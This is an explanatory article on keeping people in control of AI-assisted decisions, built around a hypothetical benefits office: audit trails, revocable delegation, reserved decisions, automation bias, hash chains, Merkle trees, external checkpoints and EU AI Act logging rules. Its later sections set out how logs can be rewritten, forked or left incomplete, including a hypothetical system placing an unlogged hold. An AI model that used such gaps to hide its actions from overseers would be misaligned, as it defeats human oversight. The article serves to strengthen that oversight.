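# Audit trails, revocable delegation and decisions reserved to people as means of human control over AI-assisted decisions

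## What it means for people to control an AI-assisted decision

A decision about a person or an action is AI-assisted when an AI system contributes a score, a recommendation, a draft or a step to it, whoever formally decides. Public authorities, employers, insurers, police forces and armies make such decisions. Organisations that want to keep people in control of them rely mainly on records that others can inspect, delegation that the organisation can revoke, and rules that reserve certain decisions for people.

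A hypothetical benefits office illustrates the three means of control. It handles 10,000 claims a month and buys fraud-risk scores from a supplier. For each claim, it sends the claimant's data to the supplier's AI system, which returns a score from 0 to 100. If the score is 80 or above, as it is for 500 claims a month, the office holds the payment and opens an inquiry. Some of these claimants have hidden income, but others are honest and will miss their rent because of the hold. In EU law, the supplier is the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the office is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

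### Three safeguards and the questions they answer

An audit trail is a record of who or what did what, when, on which data and under whose authority, kept so that people can inspect it later and find out what happened. For a single claim, it would include the data the office sent, the version of the scoring model, the score, the name of the officer who put the payment on hold and the time. A claimant's lawyer can use that record to learn in June why the money stopped in March, but the record alone does not restart the payment.

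Revocable delegation means giving authority, access or data to another party or a system on terms that let the giver take it back. The benefits office may not notice everything it has handed over, which includes the claimants' data, a connection through which the supplier's system reads new claims and, if the software places holds by itself, the power to stop a claimant's payments. Revocation means both the act of withdrawing these things and the process that makes the withdrawal take effect. The act can happen without taking full effect, as when the office cancels the contract on Monday but the supplier keeps its copy of the data and last week's scores stay in 500 open files.

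A reserved decision, also called human custody of a decision, is one that a rule requires a person to make. "Only an officer may hold a payment" is such a rule.

Each safeguard depends on the others. An officer who must decide needs the record to see what the score was based on, and a manager who learns from the record that the score has gone wrong needs a way to switch it off.

### Approving, monitoring and setting policy

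A decision is solely automated if no person involved in it could have changed the result. Legal tests differ in detail, but the Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a decision as "solely" automated when it lacks meaningful human intervention, so a person's presence alone is not enough to take a decision out of that category. *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that human supervision makes a decision non-automated as a common myth.

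*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the benefits office, a score of 83 is a prediction, the label "hold" beside it is a recommendation, the choice to hold is the decision, and the payment software executes it. If every score of 83 leads to a hold in practice, the officer who presses the button is executing the decision rather than making it, and the score may be the real decision. Baum and Laux note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted a similar view of credit scoring.

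Baum and Laux classify human involvement by its causal role in the decision. A person is "in the loop", like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is "on the loop", like a switch, if the process runs by default but the person can stop or change the outcome. An older scale of automation levels puts the two one step apart, since at one level the computer acts if a human approves and at the next it acts unless a human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the kind of role the human has, and the benefits office example supports them. If the officer goes home on a Friday afternoon with 60 proposed holds waiting, all 60 households still get their money under an approval rule, but under a veto rule the holds take effect and none of the households is paid.

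Other people involved never handle a live case. A manager may set the threshold at 80, exempt disability benefits from scoring and require that any claim from a household with children go to an officer. Baum and Laux count such advance limits as a form of control, provided the manager can inspect the results and revise the limits. A setting that nobody can revisit is just part of the design. A quality team that reads last week's log can change next week's holds, but the harm from last week's has already happened. Delay alone does not weaken a check. If the software gathers proposed holds overnight and releases them at nine in the morning, a supervisor who reads the list at eight can still prevent all of them.

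Advance limits have drawn more interest as organisations deploy software agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks of many steps on someone's behalf. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and periodically reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to protect her commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. The paper proposes that she write down rules, values and conditions for handing a matter back to her, then inspect the agent's logs and revise what she wrote. The argument is philosophical and is not backed by a trial. The paper acknowledges that she may specify the wrong rules, the system may misread or break them, and her inspection may miss the error. It also presents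 the scheme as an addition to case-by-case intervention. The benefits office would need both, because even a well-chosen threshold cannot identify an individual family whose score is wrong.

A person can hold any of these positions without doing anything useful. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines human oversight broadly as the supervision of an AI system by at least one person who typically has authority to influence its operations or effects. Baum and Laux also require the overseer to be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. An officer who clicks "approve" on all 500 holds is a gate but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor may protect claimants better than such an approver. That seems right, though it compares a good monitor with a bad approver.

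### Automation bias

Automation bias is a better-documented explanation than idleness for the officer who approves everything. It is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on pilots' decision aids, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite contrary signs. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The benefits officer makes a commission error by holding an honest claimant's payment because the claim scored 91, and an omission error by paying out on a forged tenancy agreement because the claim scored 12. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experimenters have found the bias in both novices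 and experts.

According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a wrong decision shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach. The paper distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. If the claimant's file contains a payslip that explains the suspicious deposit, an officer who never opens it shows the weak form, which the paper likens to negligence. An officer who reads and understands the payslip but still holds the payment because the score is 91 shows the strong form, having handed her judgment to the machine. The two forms are unlikely to have the same remedy, since a prompt to open the file would help the first officer but do little for the second. People also make the opposite error of rejecting advice from systems that outperform them, so a high rate of overrides (a reviewer's rejections or replacements of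 the system's output) does not prove good judgment.

Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. In the benefits office, a rule that requires a human decision only for holds gives one officer about 25 cases per working day, or about 19 minutes for each. A rule that requires her to review all 10,000 scores gives her 500 a day, or less than a minute for each. Errors made at that pace are a failure of management, and blaming the officer's psychology would hide that. In practice the two kinds of error are hard to separate, because workload and time pressure also make the bias worse. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) stresses that productivity targets and repeated experience of helpful output can make deference a rational choice for an official, and that an official who has grown used to deferring becomes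 worse at spotting even obvious errors.

Long use of an AI system may also change how an officer judges cases. Baum and Laux describe a predictive system that has reshaped a hospital clinician's sense of which patients are in danger, so that even her disagreements with it draw on its categories. A benefits officer who has worked with risk scores for three years could be in the same position, reviewing cases sincerely but with much less independence than her formal role implies.

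### Tracking and tracing

A person can be present, approve a decision and mean well without controlling it. The most influential philosophical account of what control requires came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" had become a popular demand without an agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two necessary conditions for such control, which they called tracking and tracing.

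Tracking requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test is counterfactual and they adapt it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If the relevant reason for a hold is that the claimant has hidden income, two statements must be true:

- had the claimant hidden income, the system would have flagged the claim;
- had the claimant hidden nothing, it would not have flagged the claim.

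Good test results do not prove that either condition is met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a fraud score that relies on frequent changes of address could perform well for a while even though it was measuring insecure housing. A probabilistic system can meet the conditions without being perfect, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be before it is used to stop a family's income.

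The system must also respond to changes in what people want from it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature and ignores the humidity. If the ministry decides that late paperwork from hospital patients should no longer count against them, their scores should fall. A system can also serve people's immediate aims while failing their broader ones. Baum, Kiener and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but fails the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a fraud score might be excellent at finding hidden income but be part of a system that defeats the office's larger purpose of getting money to people in need on time.

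Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from ordinary moral judgment. A drunk driver who could not have braked in time is still responsible because the accident traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody able and motivated to prevent the harm, so an officer's username in the audit trail does not satisfy the condition, because it only identifies somebody to blame.

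Either condition can hold without the other. For example, the score might correctly identify hidden income, and the supplier might update it whenever the rules change. But if the analyst at the office who understood it left a year ago, and the supplier's engineers regard benefits decisions as the office's responsibility, the system meets the tracking condition but not the tracing one. Claimants notice nothing until the labour market shifts and the score starts producing errors that no one was in a position to foresee.

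Suppose instead that the head of the fraud team knows the model well and accepts responsibility for it. In March the office decides that moving house is no longer a ground for suspicion, but the supplier revises the model only once a year, in December, and the contract does not let her suspend it before then. Tracing holds, but for nine months the system does not track the office's reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also say that her responsibility exceeds her authority, when the two should match. Letting her revoke the delegation to the model would close that gap.

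The failure is hardest to spot when each group meets only half of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. A similar split between the supplier's engineers and the benefits managers would be familiar from many software purchases. The two organisations together have the necessary knowledge, but no single person both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, as the condition requires.

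The account does not specify whose reasons count, and those who proposed it accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. By the same logic, a minister who wanted a score that frightens people away from claiming benefits could have that score fully under control. We can use the two conditions to judge whether people are in control, but not whether they are acting rightly. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that the concept also remains relatively vague and contested in law.

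### The stated safeguard, the mechanism and the evidence

Tracking and tracing are demanding ideals, and an inspector who visits the benefits office needs something easier to check. A legal commentary on Mondaq starts from a sentence found in many AI policies, "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review", and points out how little it settles: who reviews, what they see, how long they have, and whether they can refuse without penalty. The commentary separates three things that people call a control. One is the safeguard as stated in a policy or contract. Another is the mechanism that carries it out. The last is the evidence that the mechanism operated. Auditors have long worked with a similar distinction. The same test applies, in everything that follows, to audit trails, revocable delegation and reserved decisions alike. For the benefits office it looks like this:

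| Safeguard | Wording in the policy | Mechanism | Evidence that it operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | "We record every score and every hold." | Software writes an entry whenever a score arrives or anyone holds or releases a payment | Entries that match the month's 10,000 claims; a sample of cases that an outsider can reconstruct |
| Revocable delegation | "We may end the supplier's access at any time." | An access key that the office can disable; a manual route for claims | A dated drill that shows how soon scoring stopped and whether payments continued |
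| Reserved decision | "An officer decides every hold." | Payment software that refuses a hold without an officer's decision; time, files and authority to say no | Reasons on file, time per case, overrides, results on cases with known errors |

The Mondaq commentary breaks the review mechanism into elements that an outsider can ask about, including what triggers the review, who performs it, what information and practical authority that person has, and whether the review comes before or after the action. A reviewer who is allowed to reject outputs but has several hundred items to clear by evening cannot use that authority in practice. In a checklist for human intervention, the EDPS (2026) states that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how it is designed and implemented in practice, and that riskier processing needs more formal and more robust arrangements.

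Evidence of human control can mislead. An approval entry may prove only that someone's credentials were in use at 10:42, and a thoroughly documented process can still fail. If the officer overrode none of last month's 500 holds, the score may have been right every time, or she may have stopped reading the cases. To find out, the office would have to have someone recheck a sample of the holds without seeing the score, or insert some holds it already knows to be wrong to see whether she overrides them.

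## How an audit trail is built and protected against alteration

A lawyer who asks in June why her client's payment stopped in March did not see the decision and has no reason to take the word of the office that made it. The audit trail is useful to her if one entry contains enough to reconstruct the decision and she can find out whether anyone has changed that entry since. Whether she can reconstruct the decision depends on which fields the office records, while detecting a change requires cryptography and an outside party that keeps a few short strings of characters.

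### What one entry contains

Suppose an officer held the payment on claim 4412 after the supplier's system scored it 91. An entry for that hold, with invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Claim 4412: stated income, rent, household size and bank deposits, as sent at 10:31:07 on 12 March | Look for mistakes in the data |
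| Model version | Risk model 3.2 | Have the claim scored again; find other claims that the same version scored |
| Output | Score 91, label "hold", main factor: a deposit of €1,900 on 27 February | Compare the score with the threshold of 80 |
| What the reviewer saw | Score, label, main factor and claim form; payslip on file, not opened | Tell whether contrary evidence was within reach |
| Reviewer's action and reason | Held the payment: "unexplained deposit" | Test the reason against the file |
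| Time | Case opened 10:40:12, decision 10:42:03 | See how long the review took |
| Authorising person | Officer 27 for the hold; head of the fraud team for the rule that sends scores of 80 and above to review | Know whom to question, and check that they had the power to decide |

The lawyer learns from this entry that the officer decided in 111 seconds, although her workload allowed about 19 minutes, and that she never opened the payslip that explains the deposit. This is the weak form of automation bias. If the payslip had been open on her screen, the same hold would look more like the strong form. The lawyer could not tell the two apart from a log containing only the score, the hold and a username. The field recording what the reviewer saw is easy to forget because the supplier's system does not produce it, so the office has to build it into its own case software.

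The supplier can use the recorded model version to run the claim again, as long as it has kept version 3.2. Rerunning works well for a fixed scoring formula, but a language model may give a different answer the second time. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a recorder for software agents that stores each model response and plays it back when someone reconstructs the run. In ten test scenarios, the replay never called a live model. However, only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the recorder did not yet play back the tools' responses.

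An agent that takes many steps needs a longer entry. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, record eight things about each step:

- the action the model proposed;
- the rules that applied to it, and whether they allowed it;
- any human approval, including the request the approver saw;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects;
- the sources the agent had used, and whether it was working in a test or a live environment;
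- the versions of the software;
- the agent that delegated the task, and how much authority it passed on.

Recording the proposal separately from the command lets a reader see when the two differ, as when an officer approves a hold on one claim and the agent stops every payment to the household. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models and versions, raises privacy concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. They want the approval field to carry a digital signature covering the particular action. Such a signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check.

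Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check on a destructive command. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a lookup in the dedicated field returned only the correct one. They planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so the difference might be smaller for an investigator with a real incident and a mature search tool.

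### Hashes and hash chains

Well-chosen fields do not prevent someone with database access from changing "not opened" to "opened" after a lawyer's letter arrives. Hashes can make the change detectable. A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and for practical purposes any change gives a different one. The widely used SHA-256 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added to the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover data from their hash unless the data can be guessed.

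A computer hashes an entry's bytes regardless of their meaning, so the office must first choose a single format for all entries. If one program writes a time as 10:42 and another as 10:42:00, the hashes differ even though nobody has tampered with the log. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, treats this formatting step as part of the log's security and asks for explicit rules on ordering, character encoding and timestamps.

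Hashing each entry separately would not help much, since a forger could replace the entry and its hash together. A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. To get h(3), the software joins h(2) to entry 3 and hashes the result. Suppose the log consists of eight holds and claim 4412 is entry 3. In June somebody changes "not opened" to "opened". The table shows what a checker finds when recomputing the chain. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

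| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5e1a | 5e1a | yes |
| 2 | c07d | c07d | yes |
| 3 (altered) | 91b4 | 2fe8 | no |
| 4 | a3c6 | 70d1 | no |
| 5 | 18f9 | e45b | no |
| 6 | d62e | 0c97 | no |
| 7 | 4b70 | b8a2 | no |
| 8 | f315 | 6d3c | no |

If the forger replaces only the third stored hash with 2fe8, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because the stored h(4) was computed from the old h(3). To hide the change, the forger must replace all six hashes from h(3) to h(8). Deleting entry 3 or swapping it with entry 4 also breaks the chain. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's history of the method, Haber and Stornetta first linked hashes this way to time-stamp documents, and Schneier and Kelsey applied related techniques to logs on machines that an attacker might later take over.

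A hash chain is weakest at its end. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. Each entry carried the hash of the one before it, so the chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, which had no entry after it.

Checking a chain also takes a lot of data. A lawyer who trusts h(8) and wants to verify entry 3 needs h(2), entry 3 and all five later entries, which concern other people's claims. In a log of millions of entries this becomes impractical.

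### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets her check one entry without receiving the others. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. For the eight holds, L3 is the hash of entry 3, and H(3-4) is the hash of L3 and L4 joined together:

```
                        root
               /                    \
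          H(1-4)                    H(5-8)
         /      \                  /      \
    H(1-2)      H(3-4)        H(5-6)      H(7-8)
    /   \       /   \         /   \       /   \
   L1   L2     L3   L4       L5   L6     L7   L8
```

The lawyer has entry 3 and a root that she trusts. The office sends her three hashes, L4, H(1-2) and H(5-8), and she does the following:

1. She hashes entry 3 to get L3.
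2. She joins L3 to L4 and hashes them to get H(3-4).
3. She joins H(1-2) to H(3-4) and hashes them to get H(1-4).
4. She joins H(1-4) to H(5-8) and hashes them, which should give the root.

If the result equals her root, the log contained entry 3 exactly as she sees it. A different entry would give a different L3, and the office could not make the result match her root by sending other values for the three hashes, because it would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere on the path to the root.

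She needs three hashes because the tree has three levels above the entries, and every doubling of the log adds only one more. A month's 10,000 scores need 14. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of that size, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. The prototype in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) could prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million with about 3 KB of data, whereas a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. The 27 hashes needed for a log of that size would take less than 1 KB at 32 bytes each, so the 3 KB presumably includes other material, such as the event itself.

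The main novelty in Crosby and Wallach's design is a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log extends an earlier one without rewriting it. Suppose an auditor noted the root, H(1-4), when the log had four entries. The auditor now sees the root for eight entries and asks the office for H(5-8). If H(1-4) and H(5-8) together hash to the new root, the auditor knows, without reading the first four entries, that they are unchanged. When the number of entries in the older log is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but its length still grows only with the number of levels in the tree.

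### Checkpoints outside the office

None of this stops the office from rewriting its own log. Whoever controls the computer can change entry 3, build a new tree and present the new root as the original. Zhang's system, PunkGo, keeps a Merkle tree of everything an agent does on a person's own machine, and Zhang acknowledges that anyone with full administrative access to that machine could rebuild the tree. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested needed about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, the office could rebuild a year's log of 120,000 entries in about six seconds. The lawyer would then receive a false entry with a handful of hashes and a root that match it.

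The office cannot change a root that somebody else already holds. Suppose it sends the root every evening to the national audit office, which files it with the date. In June the lawyer asks the audit office for the root of 12 March. The rewritten log produces a different root, and the office has no practical way to make the two match. These outside copies, called checkpoints, take 32 bytes each, and the audit office learns nothing about any claimant from them.

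Crosby and Wallach assume that the keeper of the log is completely untrustworthy and that at least one auditor is honest. They require anyone who submits an entry to pass the resulting signed root to auditors immediately, before that person can be drawn into a cover-up. They also point out that if nobody examines a log, tampering goes undetected, however good the mathematics. A stored checkpoint therefore helps only if someone compares it with the log.

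If checkpoints are made only in the evening, somebody could alter the 10:42 entry at four in the afternoon and leave no trace. Hourly checkpoints would reduce the time available for such a change to an hour. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator may deliberately delay a checkpoint, so the recipient has to notice when one is late and ask why.

An office could also keep two logs, one for the auditor and another for claimants, and each would pass every internal test. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such forks at ten positions. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree detected any of them, but comparison with outside checkpoints detected all ten. Everyone therefore has to receive the same checkpoint, which can be ensured by publishing it or by having recipients compare their roots with one another.

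Bindschaedler and colleagues send their checkpoints to a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers, so that two organisations in dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They accept that storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties already share an auditor. A benefits office and its claimants are subject to the same courts and public auditors, so a blockchain seems to add little there.

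#### Certificate Transparency

The web has used this design for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for its identity. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, an impostor can obtain a certificate for the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs that store them in Merkle trees. The bank can then search the logs for certificates it never requested. Zhang describes a system that protects billions of certificates and offers proofs that a certificate is in a log and that different versions of the log are consistent. The system relies on outsiders comparing roots to catch a log that shows different histories to different people.

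Certificate Transparency shows that the method works at scale, but some of its other features are harder to copy. Certificates are public, so anyone can search the logs for suspicious ones, whereas a benefits office can publish its root hashes but not its entries. Major browsers such as Chrome and Safari also reject public certificates that lack a log's signed promise to include them, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to submit every certificate. The benefits office's payment software could do something similar by refusing any hold that lacks a receipt from the log. Without that check, a hold could go unlogged and the hashes would not reveal it, because they protect only the entries already in the log.

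Products for tracing the work of AI agents mostly lack these protections. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident. He promotes a competing system, but the finding is easy to check. Amazon's CloudTrail comes closer because it provides signed hashes of its log files. But it covers calls to Amazon's services rather than the content of an agent's prompts and responses, and users still have to trust Amazon as the operator.

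### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

EU law requires much less than the cryptographers do. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system that scores benefit claims would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III covers access to essential services. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider monitor the system after its release and the deployer monitor it in use.

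Article 12 sets out minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. These logs must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For the benefits office, the Article sets goals but does not specify which fields to log, so a log without the reviewer's reasons or a picture of her screen might comply. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Article does not require cryptographic tamper evidence either.

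Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26(6) the deployer, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The supplier would keep the scoring logs on its own servers, and the office would keep the logs in its systems. If the office kept its logs for only six months, it could delete the entry of 12 March in mid-September, and the entry would then be unavailable to a tribunal hearing the claimant's appeal in November. For a system that stops people's income, an appropriate period ought to last at least until any appeal has ended.

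As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change the core requirements.

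Two standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 omits. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 contains the technical specification and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act.

VDE's summary of the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging in routine operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene. For an error, the log should show its severity, the operation that failed, any retries or fallback, and whether the system notified or escalated to a person. Entries also need times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft asks organisations to decide who may read, write or delete logs, and it allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure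 storage and eventual deletion. An annex offers a sample data structure, but the draft does not impose a fixed format, so the benefits office could buy two compliant systems whose logs are incompatible.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft text of prEN 18229-1, is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It covers how to choose which events to log and continually reassess that choice, how to handle storage, retention, protection and privacy, and what instructions to give deployers. Separate sections cover events that may indicate hazards or substantial modifications, and records for remote biometric identification.

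Neither document gives suppliers legal certainty yet. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* also lists it as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, already dates it 2026, so it may be published soon or may already have been. The European draft is further behind. National standards bodies began their formal enquiry on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

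A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated 2 December, reports that the first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, has been published. It covers quality management, so suppliers still have no equivalent for logging.

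### Long retention and data protection

More detailed log entries expose more personal information. A log with the input for every claim would contain details of income, rent and household for 120,000 claims a year, including the 95 per cent in which the office never put a payment on hold. It would also record each officer's work to the second. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than their purposes need, and lets people demand erasure in some circumstances. The purpose of an audit trail, however, favours keeping everything for as long as someone might contest it, and any deletion from a hash chain shows up as tampering.

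Engineers reduce the conflict by storing the sensitive content apart from the chain. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypts the content of each event and logs only its hash and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. The chain and the tree are built from these short records. If the office later destroys the key, nobody can read the content, but the hash remains and the rest of the log can still be verified. Brömme adds that only hashes should leave the organisation, and that routine events need less elaborate treatment than approvals, data transfers or policy exceptions.

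A hash alone can still reveal the content it was made from if there are few possibilities. If the only unknown in an entry is a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

Encryption also allows selective disclosure, opening some entries while leaving the others closed. In the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, each batch of entries has a key derived from a master secret, and each entry has its own key derived from the batch key. The lawyer would receive the key to entry 3, along with the hashes that prove its place in the log. She could read her client's entry and check it against the root, but could not open the other seven. This works while the office cooperates, but if a court compels it to surrender the batch key, the recipient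 can open every entry in the batch.

The same arrangement complicates erasure. Deleting the key to one entry does not erase the entry while the batch key survives, because the software can use the batch key to generate the entry's key again. The office would have to secure the other entries in some other way and then destroy the batch key. It would also have to deal with the master secret, which can regenerate the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details still point to a person. The last condition is an obstacle for the benefits office, since a claim number and a time would identify the claimant to anyone with access to the case system.

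An office could also use erasure as an excuse, destroying the key to an embarrassing entry and citing data protection. Crosby and Wallach partly address this by labelling the events in the tree with attributes, so that the log keeper can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. If the rule were "delete scores below 80 after six months", the office could show that every hold was still there. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder produces a signed statement that it has removed a secret, without revealing the secret. After repairs to its rules, it removed all 14 types of planted credentials, such as passwords, and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. A sentence about a claimant's illness would probably be harder to detect, because it doesn't follow a recognisable pattern as passwords do.

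### What logging costs

For an office with 10,000 claims a month, the cryptography adds very little processing time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but their measurements show that these figures are totals. Plain logging already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. A month of the office's entries would take half a second to process and fill about 5 MB. Storing the claim documents and a copy of what each officer saw would take far more space than the hashes.

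Heavier use exposes larger differences between the systems:

| System | Speed | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds per entry at the median; about 30 milliseconds at the 99th percentile | Simulated agent on one machine, 10,000 entries |
| Zhang | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action at the median; about 400 actions a second | Proof of concept |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | At most 61.6 requests a second; 26.8 seconds at the 99th percentile | 314 machines in ten regions |
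| Crosby and Wallach | 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere | 80 million events on one processor core, 2009 |

The rows measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. An entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder is a single step, whereas a request in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's test delivers the record of an agent run. The 30-millisecond delays occur when the software closes a batch of 100 entries and signs the checkpoint, which a working system could do in the background. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed five real runs of a coding agent, totaling 38 events, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

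Seyedkazemi Ardebili's result is the least reassuring of the four. His system lost no records, but its throughput stayed at about 61 requests a second across a ninefold range of load, which he attributes to each worker process handling requests one at a time. At that rate the benefits office could submit a month's cases in under three minutes. A company with thousands of busy agents would have to let records queue or redesign the intake, and no checkpoint protects records while they are queued.

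Fees for outside checkpoints depend on where the checkpoints are sent and how often. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation that each blockchain checkpoint required and projected the price. For 100,000 events with a checkpoint after every 100, they projected $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A checkpoint after every ten events would raise the price on the cheaper network to $22.95. At one event per second, it would also shorten the unprotected window from 100 seconds to ten.

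## What an audit trail can prove and where records have failed

Hashes and outside checkpoints let the claimant's lawyer check that nobody has altered the entry for claim 4412, but they do not reveal a hold that the office never logged. A log has integrity if its entries are still the ones the software wrote, in the same order, and it is complete if the software recorded every event it should have.

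### Why an intact log may be incomplete

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this difference into a short proof. Suppose the benefits office claims that an officer approved every hold in March. An auditor must say whether the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. The argument has four premises:

1. The party under audit writes its own log and may sign it.
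2. It may leave out an action, but it never logs an action that did not happen.
3. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The party under audit cannot change those records.
4. A sound auditor calls the claim supported only if it is true, and contradicted only if it is false.

In one possible version of March, an officer approved all 500 holds. In another, the software also placed a 501st hold that nobody approved and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the office's log reads the same 500 entries in both versions. The claim that an officer approved every hold is true in the first version and false in the second, so she cannot call it supported or contradicted and has to leave it undecided. The signatures, the hash chain and the checkpoint at the national audit office do not help, because they cover the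 same 500 entries in both versions. To tell the versions apart, she needs a record that the 501st hold would have changed.

Disproving the claim takes less evidence. If the log shows a hold, and a complete approval log from an independent writer contains no approval for it, the claim is false even if other records are missing.

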